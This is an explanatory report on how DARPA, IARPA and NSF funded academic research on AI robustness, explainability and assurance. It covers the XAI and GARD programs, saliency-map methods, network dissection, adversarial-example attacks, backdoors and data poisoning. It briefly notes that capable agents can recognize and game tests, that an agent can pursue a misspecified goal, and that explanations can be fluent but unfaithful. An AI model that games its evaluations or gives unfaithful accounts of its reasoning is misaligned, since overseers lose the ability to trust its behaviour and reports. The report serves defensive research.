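# Defense and Government Funding of Academic Research on AI Robustness and Explainability

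## How governments fund university AI research

Since about 2016, defense, intelligence and science agencies have paid universities to make machine learning harder to deceive, easier to explain and possible to certify. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program, called a model, learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Models can be very accurate on average and still fail in ways their makers did not foresee, which is a more serious problem for an air force than for a bank. American agencies ran the best-known programs, but the European Union, Britain and China have funded related work, often under the name "trustworthy AI".

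For the safety of advanced AI, it matters which problems military and regulatory motives led governments to fund, and how much of that research would have happened anyway. The research that a program causes or speeds up is usually called its additionality. A list of publications is not enough to determine it. When the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research agency, invited proposals on deceptive inputs in *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), it noted that researchers had already proposed dozens of attacks and defenses.

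### Five terms

Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs change, whether by chance or because of an attack. A car's camera system is robust if it still reads a stop sign that has light snow or stickers on it. If someone placed the stickers to make the model misread the sign, the altered sign is an adversarial example.

Explainability means giving a person an understandable account of why a model produced an output. A bank whose software turns down a loan might tell the applicant that her short credit history counted against her. Interpretability means understanding what happens inside the model, whether or not an end user ever sees it. An engineer at the same bank might trace the model's internal calculations and discover that it infers where applicants live from other data and relies on that information. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably. *AI Forge* (2026),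 DARPA's guide for university teams, defines interpretability broadly enough to cover both.

Assurance is evidence, often partly mathematical, that a system will meet stated safety requirements. An everyday example is the calculations and test results an inspector reviews before an elevator carries passengers.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is very capable. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the agent closes them all unread. The agent has not malfunctioned, but it has not done what the company intended. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 call for research proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), includes this sort of failure, "competently achieving unintended objectives", among the behaviors that developers must prevent.

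Progress on the first four can leave that failure in place. A more robust complaints agent would keep closing complaints even when a customer tried to trick it into leaving one open. It might give a sensible-sounding account if asked for its reasons, but DARPA warns that automated explanations can turn into "fluent but unfaithful narratives". An assurance case shows only that a system meets its written requirements, and here the written requirement was wrong.

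There is still real overlap. In its AI Forge guide, DARPA distinguishes goal misspecification, where the training objective does not capture what people wanted, from goal misgeneralization, where something the model learned in training goes badly wrong in a new situation. The complaints agent is a case of misspecification. Misgeneralization is much closer to robustness, and tests under changed conditions may catch it. Of the four, interpretability probably overlaps the most, because a researcher who can read a model's internal workings might find an unintended goal that its behavior hides. Behavior alone is a weak guide because, as DARPA also notes, capable agents can learn to recognize a test and game it. Evidence that an agent cannot exceed fixed limits is also useful, even if the agent's goals turn out to be wrong.

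Safety-adjacent research is work that may help keep advanced AI safe but is done for another reason, such as security, certification or user trust. Whether such a project helps with alignment depends on which models the researchers study, which failures they look for and which requirements they take as given. Funders influence all three choices, to a degree that depends on how the money reaches the researchers.

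### The program model

DARPA, founded in 1958 in response to the Soviet Sputnik satellite, organizes its work into programs, each of which has a fixed goal, lasts a few years and is run by one program manager. According to *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016), the agency's account of its own methods, program managers come from universities, companies and government, generally for four or five years, and their badges show the date they must leave.

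A DARPA program starts as an idea from a manager, who must answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the mid-1970s, drew up. They include how people do the thing today, who would care if the program succeeded, what it will cost, and what the "midterm and final exams" will be. The director and deputy director then decide whether to approve it. The agency writes that the questions help it find advances "unlikely to happen without the agency's support", so they serve as its own additionality test, applied before work begins. Windham, in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, describes the process as mostly "bottom-up", with managers consulting the wider technical community, so academics can influence a military program well before they apply to it.

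The agency next issues a broad agency announcement (BAA), a public document in which it states a research problem and invites proposals. The GARD announcement is typical. DARPA posted it on February 12, 2019, with abstracts due two weeks later and full proposals due by April 11, a timetable that favors groups already working on the problem. The announcement divided the research into technical areas, one for theory and defenses and another for the testbed for testing those defenses. It also divided the four years of work into three phases. Reviewers were to judge proposals first on scientific merit, then on relevance to DARPA's mission, and then on cost, and the agency could accept only part of a proposal.

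The winners sign contracts or similar agreements and become "performers", DARPA's word for the universities, companies and laboratories that do the research. The sums can be large by academic standards. For its Explainable AI program, DARPA expected to fund eight to twelve main teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, according to the program manager's briefing to bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). Performers usually keep the rights to their software. DARPA also wanted publications from GARD, so a professor's papers for the program could also count toward tenure.

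The main difference between this model and an ordinary grant is that a separate test and evaluation team measures what performers deliver. In GARD, no organization could build both defenses and the testbed, and a government evaluator, whom DARPA recruited outside the call for proposals, ran the tests. In the first phase, an image defense had to recover more than 30 percent of the accuracy lost to an attack. The target rose to more than 70 percent in the second phase and more than 95 percent in the third. Evaluators do not always set the test problems from the start. In the Explainable AI program, teams used their own problems in the first phase and faced common ones only in the second.

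The US government set up the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) in 2006 to serve its intelligence agencies, and modeled it on DARPA. IARPA puts at least as much weight on testing as DARPA does. According to IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, its program managers write the test criteria and milestones themselves. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said in Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017) that "we spend the most time on independent third-party evaluations".

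Phases let a funder stop partway, since an agency can price each phase as an option and decline to take up the next. DARPA also cancels whole programs. At the end of 2015 it stopped developing a cheap satellite launcher after tests showed that the propellant was dangerously volatile, and by then commercial firms were making progress on launch costs. If a program is completed, the manager's last task is transition, which means handing the results to an agency or company that will use them. One DARPA manager said this can take up to five or ten years, longer than most managers stay. IARPA passes its results to the intelligence agencies and deploys nothing in the field itself.

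### The grant model

In the grant model, researchers propose projects and their peers review them. The main American example is NSF, founded in 1950. An NSF program officer usually picks three to ten outside experts to review each proposal for intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the benefit to society). The officer considers their advice and recommends a decision to a division director.

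Many NSF calls are broad enough to cover almost any topic in a field. Others are narrower and give NSF considerable influence over what researchers study. The 2023 call on safe learning systems offered $20 million over two years, for about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 in total over as long as three years. DARPA had planned to pay its smallest Explainable AI teams about that much every year. The table compares the NSF call's terms with those of GARD.

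| What the funder can set | DARPA, GARD (2019) | NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Defenses against inputs that deceive a model | Learning systems with rigorous evidence of safety |
| Exclusions | Data theft and privacy, general noise, military datasets, inventing new attacks | Security against adversaries; safety gains that merely follow from better accuracy |
| Metrics | Two main formulas, with targets for every phase | Researchers choose a notion of safety and must state it precisely |
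| Datasets | Large image collections, plus audio or video | Researchers choose; larger projects must experiment on an actual learning system |
| Deliverables | Source code, test results, papers, quarterly technical reports, monthly financial reports | Annual and final reports, and a public summary |
| Renewal | Possible decision after each phase | Fixed term; missing reports hold up further money |

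NSF had most of its influence on the research before it awarded grants. If a proposal lacked any of four required sections, which included a safety plan and a validation plan, NSF returned it unread. After the award, no outside group tested the results, and researchers could pursue a surprising finding more freely than a team that had to meet a set target. The drawback is that nine teams with different definitions of safety are hard to compare.

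DARPA and NSF both funded robustness research, but each excluded roughly what the other funded. DARPA wanted protection from attackers and excluded general robustness to noise, while NSF wanted systems that work reliably in unforeseen conditions and excluded work on attacks. A university group whose method dealt with both problems would have had to present it as two different projects.

Research councils in other countries also rely on peer review, with variations. The European Research Council, which began in 2007, lets applicants choose their topics. Horizon Europe, the European Union's general research program for 2021 to 2027, issues many calls for proposals on set topics with expected outcomes and deliverables, so it falls somewhere between the two models.

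NSF's own grantmaking practice is unsettled. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed rules that would give political appointees the final say on research grants (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). NSF planned to align its grantmaking with the rules but put the plan on hold in November (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). Its acting head had meanwhile announced fewer, consolidated funding calls (Stone, 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*).

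NSF is also making fewer new grants. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Nature*, put the expected number of new NSF awards for the 2026 fiscal year at about 6,100, 46 percent below the average for 2021 to 2024. One reason is that NSF now pays most new grants in full at the start, whereas it used to pay many year by year. This leaves less money for new projects in the short run and removes one of the few sources of leverage NSF had over a team after the award.

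### The agencies and their programs

DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded research on explaining AI systems to the people who use their output. In 2017 the agency also announced Assured Autonomy, a program to produce evidence that vehicles and other machines with learning components would operate safely. Its GARD program, on deceptive inputs, was planned to run for four years from December 2019. IARPA's TrojAI program, which began in 2019, funded research on countering trojans (also known as backdoors), which are hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model and that appear only when a chosen trigger is present.

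NSF and Amazon jointly funded research on fairness in AI from 2019. In 2023 and 2024, NSF funded its safe learning systems program with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Outside the United States, the main funders are the European Union, chiefly through Horizon Europe; UK Research and Innovation, which has combined the British research councils since 2018; and the National Natural Science Foundation of China, founded in 1986.

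AI Forge, the newest American program, combines features of both models. DARPA and NSF developed it together and opened it in 2026 to university teams for work on interpretability, robustness and the control of AI systems. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the program's public website, a university submits one short abstract on one challenge from a government list. A governing council chooses which teams may pitch in person, and then which of those receive a 12-month subcontract, capped at $1.5 million in the first round.

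IARPA has recently turned more toward companies. The five AI programs it launched in 2026 use a type of prototype agreement meant to attract commercial firms, according to ExecutiveGov's *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*. None of the programs is about robustness or explainability; their subjects include circuit design, coded slang and using a video's sound to work out where it was filmed.

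## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2017 to 2021

DARPA designed its Explainable AI program, or XAI, for two kinds of users, both described in the call for proposals that Gunning, the program's first manager, issued in August 2016. One is an intelligence analyst whose software searches large collections of video and text and recommends items to investigate. Because the software raises false alarms and can get worse as the data change, the analyst must decide which recommendations deserve more time. The other is a test operator who tries out a new autonomous aircraft or vehicle and decides which missions to trust it with, including some that its designers never planned for. In slides for bidders, Gunning expressed these users' needs as questions for the machine, such as "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

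The program aimed to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. For an analyst to trust the software appropriately, she needs explanations that help her identify its bad recommendations. An explanation that makes her trust every recommendation more does harm if some of them are wrong.

### The plan

In its call for proposals, DARPA attributed the explainability problem to the success of machine learning. Early AI programs followed logical rules and could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and failed easily in real conditions. Neural networks and other learned models performed much better but produced no readable trace.

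DARPA also assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, are easy to follow but often less accurate than deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Gunning's slides illustrated this tension with a chart of many types of model, but the explainability axis was labeled "notional", so the chart was not evidence for the assumption.

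DARPA wanted a range of methods that future developers could choose from, and its call for proposals suggested three strategies. Deep explanation meant changing neural networks so that their internal features were easier to describe. Interpretable models had a simpler or more causal structure from the start. Model induction treated any model as a black box and inferred a simpler approximation from its inputs and outputs.

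Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), the program's managers and its evaluator, reported evidence in their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, that explainability can improve performance. This partly contradicts the assumed trade-off between the two. They suggested that training a system to explain its answers gives it extra feedback, which can help it learn more useful features, though they did not expect this in every case.

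The program had three technical areas. In the first, teams built systems that combined a learned model with an interface for explaining it. In the second, one team studied the psychology of explanation. The third was evaluation, which DARPA did not open to bids because the government had its own evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory.

Teams in the first area could choose between two challenge problems. The data analysis problem required a system to classify events in mixed collections of video, images and other data, and to explain its choices to a user such as an analyst. The autonomy problem required a system to control a simulated vehicle or similar agent using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. DARPA wanted explanations of high-level decisions, such as where to fly next, and had little interest in low-level motor control.

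DARPA selected eleven development teams. Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both. Universities led seven of the teams. Companies and research institutes led the other four, which had university partners. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the psychology team. Work began in May 2017.

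### Network dissection

A neural network for images consists of layers of computing units, often called neurons. Each unit responds more strongly to some parts of an image than to others, and the grid of its responses is called its activation map. Network dissection tests whether a unit responds to something people have a word for, such as a lamp.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) published the original method in *Network Dissection* in April 2017, a month before the program's teams started work. Their funding came from NSF, a Navy-funded fellowship and several companies, not DARPA. Their laboratory at MIT was part of the team led by the defense contractor Raytheon BBN. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) extended the method later that year in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* and acknowledged XAI funding.

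The method has five steps:

1. Assemble a collection of labeled images. The MIT researchers combined existing collections into one with 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers.
2. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
3. Find the threshold that only the strongest 0.5 percent of the unit's responses exceed, across all images.
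4. Enlarge each map to the size of the labeled image and keep only the area above the threshold.
5. Compare that area with the labeled area for each concept, using a score called intersection over union. This is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts added up over the collection.

Suppose a unit's area above the threshold is 1,000 pixels and the label "lamp" covers 1,500. If 500 pixels are in both, then 2,000 are in at least one, and the score is 500 ÷ 2,000 = 0.25. If "window" covers 9,000 pixels and shares 200 with the unit's area, its score is 200 ÷ 9,800, or about 0.02, so the unit gets the label with the higher score, "lamp".

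Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. This is a low cutoff, since two areas of equal size pass it when they share only about 8 percent of their pixels. A much higher cutoff would be hard to meet for large objects because the method keeps so little of each unit's response. The researchers found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

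They also asked people to check the labels. In the last of the five image-processing layers of AlexNet, an early image network, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the human-written ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. The method was therefore better at naming objects and parts than at naming the simple patterns that early layers detect.

Another experiment tested whether single units are the right thing to label. The researchers replaced AlexNet's 256 units in that last layer with random blends of them, using a mathematical rotation that loses no information. The rest of the network could be adjusted to work exactly as well as before, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 percent. Individual units thus had a meaning that random blends mostly lacked, which measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed.

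The method can find only concepts that are in the image collection. A good match also does not prove that the network uses the unit for a particular decision. Raytheon BBN's team wanted to turn active units into sentences like "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". To justify the word "because", the team would need evidence that the wheel unit affected the answer, which the overlap score does not provide.

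### RISE

RISE explains a single decision by a model without access to the model's internals. It produces a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the model's answer. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) developed RISE at Boston University with partial support from XAI. The university was a partner in the team led by the University of California, Berkeley.

The method hides random parts of the image and records how the model's answer changes. It starts with a coarse grid of seven by seven cells and switches each cell on or off at random. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, smooths the edges and shifts it by a random distance. This gives a mask that leaves some regions visible and darkens others. The model scores the masked image, for example by giving the probability that it contains a goldfish. After thousands of masks, RISE computes the importance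 of each pixel *x*:

S(x) ≈ [s₁m₁(x) + s₂m₂(x) + … + s_N m_N(x)] ÷ (N × p)

Here *N* is the number of masks, *s* is the model's score for a masked image, *m(x)* is how visible the pixel is under that mask, from 0 to 1, and *p* is the average visibility, which was one half in the experiments. With four masks, for example, the scores might be 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. If a pixel on the goldfish's head is visible only under the first two, its importance is (0.9 + 0.7) ÷ (4 × 0.5) = 0.8. A background pixel visible only under the last two gets 0.2.

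In one of the researchers' examples, ResNet50, a widely used image network, detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and the researchers suggested that the network's training images might have included too few black sheep. An analyst who saw the map would know to check the network's answers on dark animals.

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two automatic tests of a map's quality. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their supposed importance, and the model's score should fall quickly if the map is right. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so the score should rise quickly. The table gives the results for ResNet50.

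| Method | How it works | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Random masks | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | Fits a simple model to the answers on altered images | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | Uses signals from inside the network | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | Covers one square at a time | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE did best on both tests, but they resemble the method itself, which also hides pixels and records the model's score. Results were mixed on a more independent test, which checks whether the brightest point of the map lies on the object. RISE beat all its competitors on one network and came close to the best method on ResNet50. The researchers pointed out that this test is also flawed. If a model recognizes cows by the grass around them, an accurate map should highlight the grass, but the test would count this as a miss.

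RISE is slow, since the experiments used 4,000 to 8,000 masks for each image. Some of its maps are noisy. The maps also show only where the important pixels are, so the analyst still has to guess what about the black sheep caused the model's error.

### How the program tested explanations

DARPA wanted to know whether explanations helped people, which automatic scores cannot measure. Gunning and Aha list five things to measure: the quality of the explanation against set criteria, the user's satisfaction with it, how well the user understands the system, how well the user does the task, and whether the user trusts the system when it is right and doubts it when it is wrong. DARPA planned to compare people who got full, partial or no explanations from an explainable system, and people who used an ordinary system that could not produce explanations.

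About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 or so worked on their own, many through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

For the final year, Eric Vorm's group at the Naval Research Laboratory developed an explanation scoring system that rated the design of the teams' user studies. Evaluators assessed each study's task, explanations, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A high score meant that a team had run a sound experiment, whether or not its explanations had worked. The program had no real equivalent of GARD's targets for recovered accuracy.

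### A study of a game-playing agent

Oregon State University's study of an agent that plays a strategy game shows how hard it was to get a simple answer. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people. Co-author Alan Fern led the university's XAI team, according to Gunning's November 2017 program update, and co-author Margaret Burnett was a member.

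The researchers built their own game because commercial ones were too complex for a controlled experiment. At each turn, the agent had to attack an object in one of four parts of the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies were damaged. It was trained on 30,000 games. For each possible target, it estimated its future points from each of six types of event, such as the destruction of an enemy fort, and it attacked the target with the highest total.

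One kind of explanation, called reward bars, displayed those six estimates for every option. The other kind used saliency maps. To make them, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30 percent, and colored the object more brightly the more the agent's estimates changed.

The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of four conditions: reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. None of the participants studied computer science or had taken an AI course, though 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours. On each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's next target, then saw what it did along with any explanation their condition included. At the end, they wrote how they thought the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the answers with a scoring guide.

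People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if the explanations made no difference). The researchers also found a clear benefit when they compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086), above the usual cutoff of 0.05 for statistical significance.

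No group got better at predicting the agent's choices over the 14 turns. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, all four groups did worse than random guessing. On three turns, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with none were the most accurate. Too much information seems to have been part of the problem, since the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

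Prediction is the more important result for DARPA's test operator, because she must decide in advance what to let the machine do. The explanations mainly helped people describe what they had already watched. The participants used a simple game for only two hours, so trained operators who spend months with one system might do better.

The agent in the study greatly overestimated how many points it would lose by harming friends, a leftover from training, when it had sometimes attacked them at random. This error was hard to see from its behavior because it appeared to attack friends only when it had no other option. The eight participants who noticed the error had all seen the reward bars. Most people with reward bars missed it, but the result is relevant to alignment because it suggests that seeing an agent's internal estimates can reveal a flaw that isn't apparent from its actions.

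### What DARPA changed

DARPA had planned to start testing all the teams on common problems in late 2018. The candidate problems in the 2017 update included answering questions about images, recognizing activities in video, driving a simulated vehicle and playing StarCraft II. The retrospective says it "quickly became clear" that trying many approaches on many kinds of problem would be more valuable, and DARPA dropped the common tests.

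This was a reasonable choice for a young field, since explaining a driving decision has little in common with explaining a search result. But it meant that nobody could say which team's explanations worked best, so an agency that wanted to buy a system for its analysts would have had to run its own comparison.

The psychology team had the more ambitious assignment of delivering, after 24 months, a computational model that could predict how effective an explanation would be. The program would then check the predictions against the other teams' results. The retrospective calls this "a bridge too far". The team instead produced a descriptive model, in which an explanation changes how the user understands the system, which affects how well the user does the task and how far the user trusts the machine. The model helped other teams decide what to measure, but they could not use it to predict which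 explanation would work, so they still needed slow, expensive experiments with people.

The team's work continued after the program ended. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, by team member Clancey, lists a large 2019 review of earlier research and a 2023 article on how rigorous tests of people working with AI need to be.

The program also produced a public toolkit that collects its code, papers and reports. One team built a tool for inspecting tampered training data and tried it on data from IARPA's TrojAI program. Berkeley researchers found that people trusted a system more if it could also take their advice. The retrospective describes this result as promising, but more trust is useful only if the system is trustworthy.

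They concluded that there was no universal solution, because a doctor, a patient and a review board need different explanations of the same diagnosis. They also wrote that measuring the effectiveness of explanations still needed much more work.

### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

While the program was running, a group of researchers, most of them at Google, found a more basic problem with saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some popular maps barely changed when the researchers destroyed what the model had learned. Such a map cannot explain the model's decision, though it may look convincing.

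In the first of two tests, they replaced a trained network's internal settings with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize the labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. If a network were trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have been about the link between scan and diagnosis.

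Guided Backprop, a method known for crisp images, failed both tests, as did a variant that combined it with Grad-CAM. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the model. Grad-CAM itself passed, and so did the plain gradient method, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would affect the model's score. Some other methods gave mixed results. Many of the values in their maps switched from positive to negative, but the maps still looked like the original bird or digit, so a person judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

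The objection applies unevenly to the program's methods. Raytheon BBN's team used Grad-CAM, which passed the test. RISE was not tested, but its maps are averages of the model's scores, so they must depend on the model to some extent. If a network with random settings gives almost the same score whichever part of the image is hidden, its RISE map will be almost flat. Network dissection labels units and does not produce this kind of map.

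Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the test images partly explained the result. Many show a single object in the center. An untrained network may highlight that object because nothing else is there, and a trained network should highlight it too. The two maps can then match even if the method works.

To test this, Yona and Greenfeld made images with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group. Guided Backprop now passed, highlighting just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. The plain gradient method also passed. These results show that failing the original test is weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed, although the tasks were too small and artificial to show that Guided Backprop is reliable on ordinary photographs.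 Yona and Greenfeld agreed that an explanation must depend on the model, but concluded that this requirement may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a survey of how researchers used saliency maps for game-playing agents, points out that even a saliency map that depends on the model can mislead people who read too much into it. The survey quotes a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is unclear what experiment could prove such a claim wrong. The Oregon State researchers avoided some of this problem by testing what people could predict.

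Later work has mostly accepted the objection. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that methods such as Guided Backprop score well on other measures but cannot help users understand a model's behavior. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-settings test to a new type of image model and reports that the model's maps changed a great deal. The paper takes this as a sign that the model really uses the highlighted regions, but the test cannot establish that. RISE also remains in use. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, recommends it because it works without access to the model's internals, which is much the same reason its inventors gave.

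By 2026 the concern had spread from images to language. The AI Forge guide, for example, warned about fluent but unfaithful explanations. A language model can produce these as easily as Guided Backprop produces a sharp outline, and randomizing the model's settings is no longer a useful check because a randomized language model writes gibberish.

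## DARPA's GARD program on attacks that deceive AI

DARPA's GARD program dealt with people who want an AI system to fail, while the agency's Explainable AI program was designed for people who might trust a system too much or too little. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), GARD's public announcement, describes a self-driving car's model that mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Hava Siegelmann, the program's first manager, said of practical machine learning that "we've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities".

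### Adversarial examples

A model processes an image as a list of numbers. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. Tiny changes to all these numbers can add up to a large effect. If each change raises the model's score for a wrong answer by 0.0001, together they raise it by about 15, which could be enough to change the answer even if a person sees no difference between the original and altered images.

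Researchers usually define "tiny" with a norm, which is a measure of the size of a change. The attacker then looks for the change δ (delta) that solves this problem:

maximize L(h(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is the correct answer and *h* is the model. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image. The attack is called norm-bounded because this change cannot exceed ε (epsilon), the attacker's budget. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker may alter every value in the image by up to 8.

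The standard way to find a good δ is projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each value in the image would increase the loss. They then move every value one small step in the direction that increases the loss, pull back any that have changed by more than the allowed amount, and repeat this dozens or hundreds of times.

That calculation requires full knowledge of the model, or "white box" access. An attacker with "black box" access can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In a blind attack, the attacker can't query the target at all, so they build the altered image on a different model and hope that it also fools the target. Any claim that a model is robust depends on a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants.

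### Adversarial training

The most promising defense in 2019 was adversarial training, which DARPA called "the Madry defense" after the computer scientist Aleksander Madry. Ordinary training looks for the model settings θ (theta) that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for settings that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

minimize over θ: the average of [ the maximum of L(h_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

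Mathematicians call this a min-max problem. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from above, and the minimum outside is the trainer's. In practice, a computer attacks a batch of training images, adjusts the model to do better on the attacked versions, and moves on to the next batch. The trainer doesn't need to know which attack method an enemy will use, as long as the enemy stays within the budget.

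The method takes a lot of computation because every training step includes a whole attack. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) applied it to an object detector, a model that finds and labels the objects in a picture. The ten rounds of training took about 32 hours each on ten graphics processors, or roughly 13 days. The detector also got worse at handling unaltered photographs. Its mean average precision, which measures how well it finds the right objects in the right places on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 49.0 to 40.2.

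A more serious problem for DARPA was that adversarial training protects only against the kind of change used in training. If a model has learned to withstand changes of up to 8 in every pixel value, the training may not help at all against a sticker, which changes a small part of the picture by far more than that. A sticker is also much easier to use on a real road than a faint pattern across everything the camera sees.

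### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's call for proposals described an arms race that the attackers were winning. Researchers published defenses, others published ways around them, and the field had become "increasingly pessimistic". Some theoretical work suggested that deep neural networks would always have adversarial examples. DARPA therefore refused to fund defenses against one specific attack and asked for methods that covered whole classes of threat. Siegelmann compared this approach to the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one.

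DARPA particularly wanted work on physical attacks. Most researchers had altered digital files already inside the system, and protecting those files does not help if the camera accurately photographs a doctored sign. The agency planned at least one physical test in every phase of the program.

DARPA also wanted researchers to look beyond still images. Every team had to work on images, because DARPA needed a common test, but also on audio, video or both. According to the call, nobody had yet published a physical attack on an audio model or a defense against one, and most video research applied image methods to one frame after another. In one of the planned audio tests, a model under attack would have to tell apart 20 speakers with the same language and accent.

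The call also covered data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. Teams could work on poisoning, attacks against finished models, or both. Poisoning can plant a hidden backdoor in a model. DARPA planned to include backdoor attacks from the second phase, though IARPA's TrojAI program concentrated on them.

Researchers had often assumed that attackers and defenders had unlimited computing power. DARPA required teams to measure how much computation each defense needed for training and use, because a drone lacks the battery power and time to run a slow one.

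### What DARPA ruled out

The call excluded several neighboring topics, mostly with a reason:

- **New attacks.** Teams had to develop and test their defenses with published attacks.
- **Ordinary noise.** An attacker can reliably produce an input that would almost never arise by chance, so robustness to noise says little about robustness to attacks.
- **Data theft and privacy.** GARD was about making models give wrong answers, and stealing their data is a different problem.
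- **Game theory, AI strategy and agent models.** DARPA considered these too broad, though teams could borrow methods from them.
- **Military systems and datasets.** The agency regarded GARD as basic research on machine learning in general.
- **General cybersecurity.** Other programs could deal with ordinary software flaws in systems that happen to use machine learning.
- **Detection alone.** A car that notices something odd about a sign still has to decide whether to stop.

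The ban on new attacks was the most awkward of these rules, because a fair test of a new defense often requires an attack designed to beat it. DARPA did allow the team that built the testbed to adapt published attacks to new conditions, and the government would renegotiate a project's terms if too few published attacks existed to support it. In practice, Liu and colleagues devised an attack on their own defense. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a 2024 paper mainly about attacks, also lists the GARD call's number in its acknowledgments.

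Excluding military data made it easier to publish everything. Bruce Draper, who took over from Siegelmann shortly before work began, said in the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *Episode 6* that all of GARD's research was open to anyone. Universities abroad could also apply. But without military data, the program could not show whether its defenses would protect the systems soldiers use.

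### How DARPA scored a defense

DARPA's two main metrics both start from four measurements of a model's accuracy:

- *N* is the accuracy with no attack.
- *P* is the accuracy under attack with no defense.
- *B* is the accuracy under attack with the baseline defense, for example adversarial training.
- *M* is the accuracy under attack with the new defense.

The defense figure of merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. The defense improvement over baseline defense (DIBD) compares its gain with that of the baseline:

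DFOM = (M − P) ÷ (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) ÷ (B − P)

Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time normally and 10 percent of the time under attack. The baseline defense raises accuracy under attack to 50 percent, and the new defense raises it to 70 percent. The DFOM is then (70 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 0.75, so the new defense recovers three quarters of the accuracy lost to the attack. The DIBD is (70 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10) = 1.5, so the new defense recovers one and a half times as much accuracy as the baseline.

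The table gives DARPA's goals for each phase, all of them minimums that a defense had to exceed.

| | Phase 1 (12 months) | Phase 2 (18 months) | Phase 3 (18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFOM, all types of input | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
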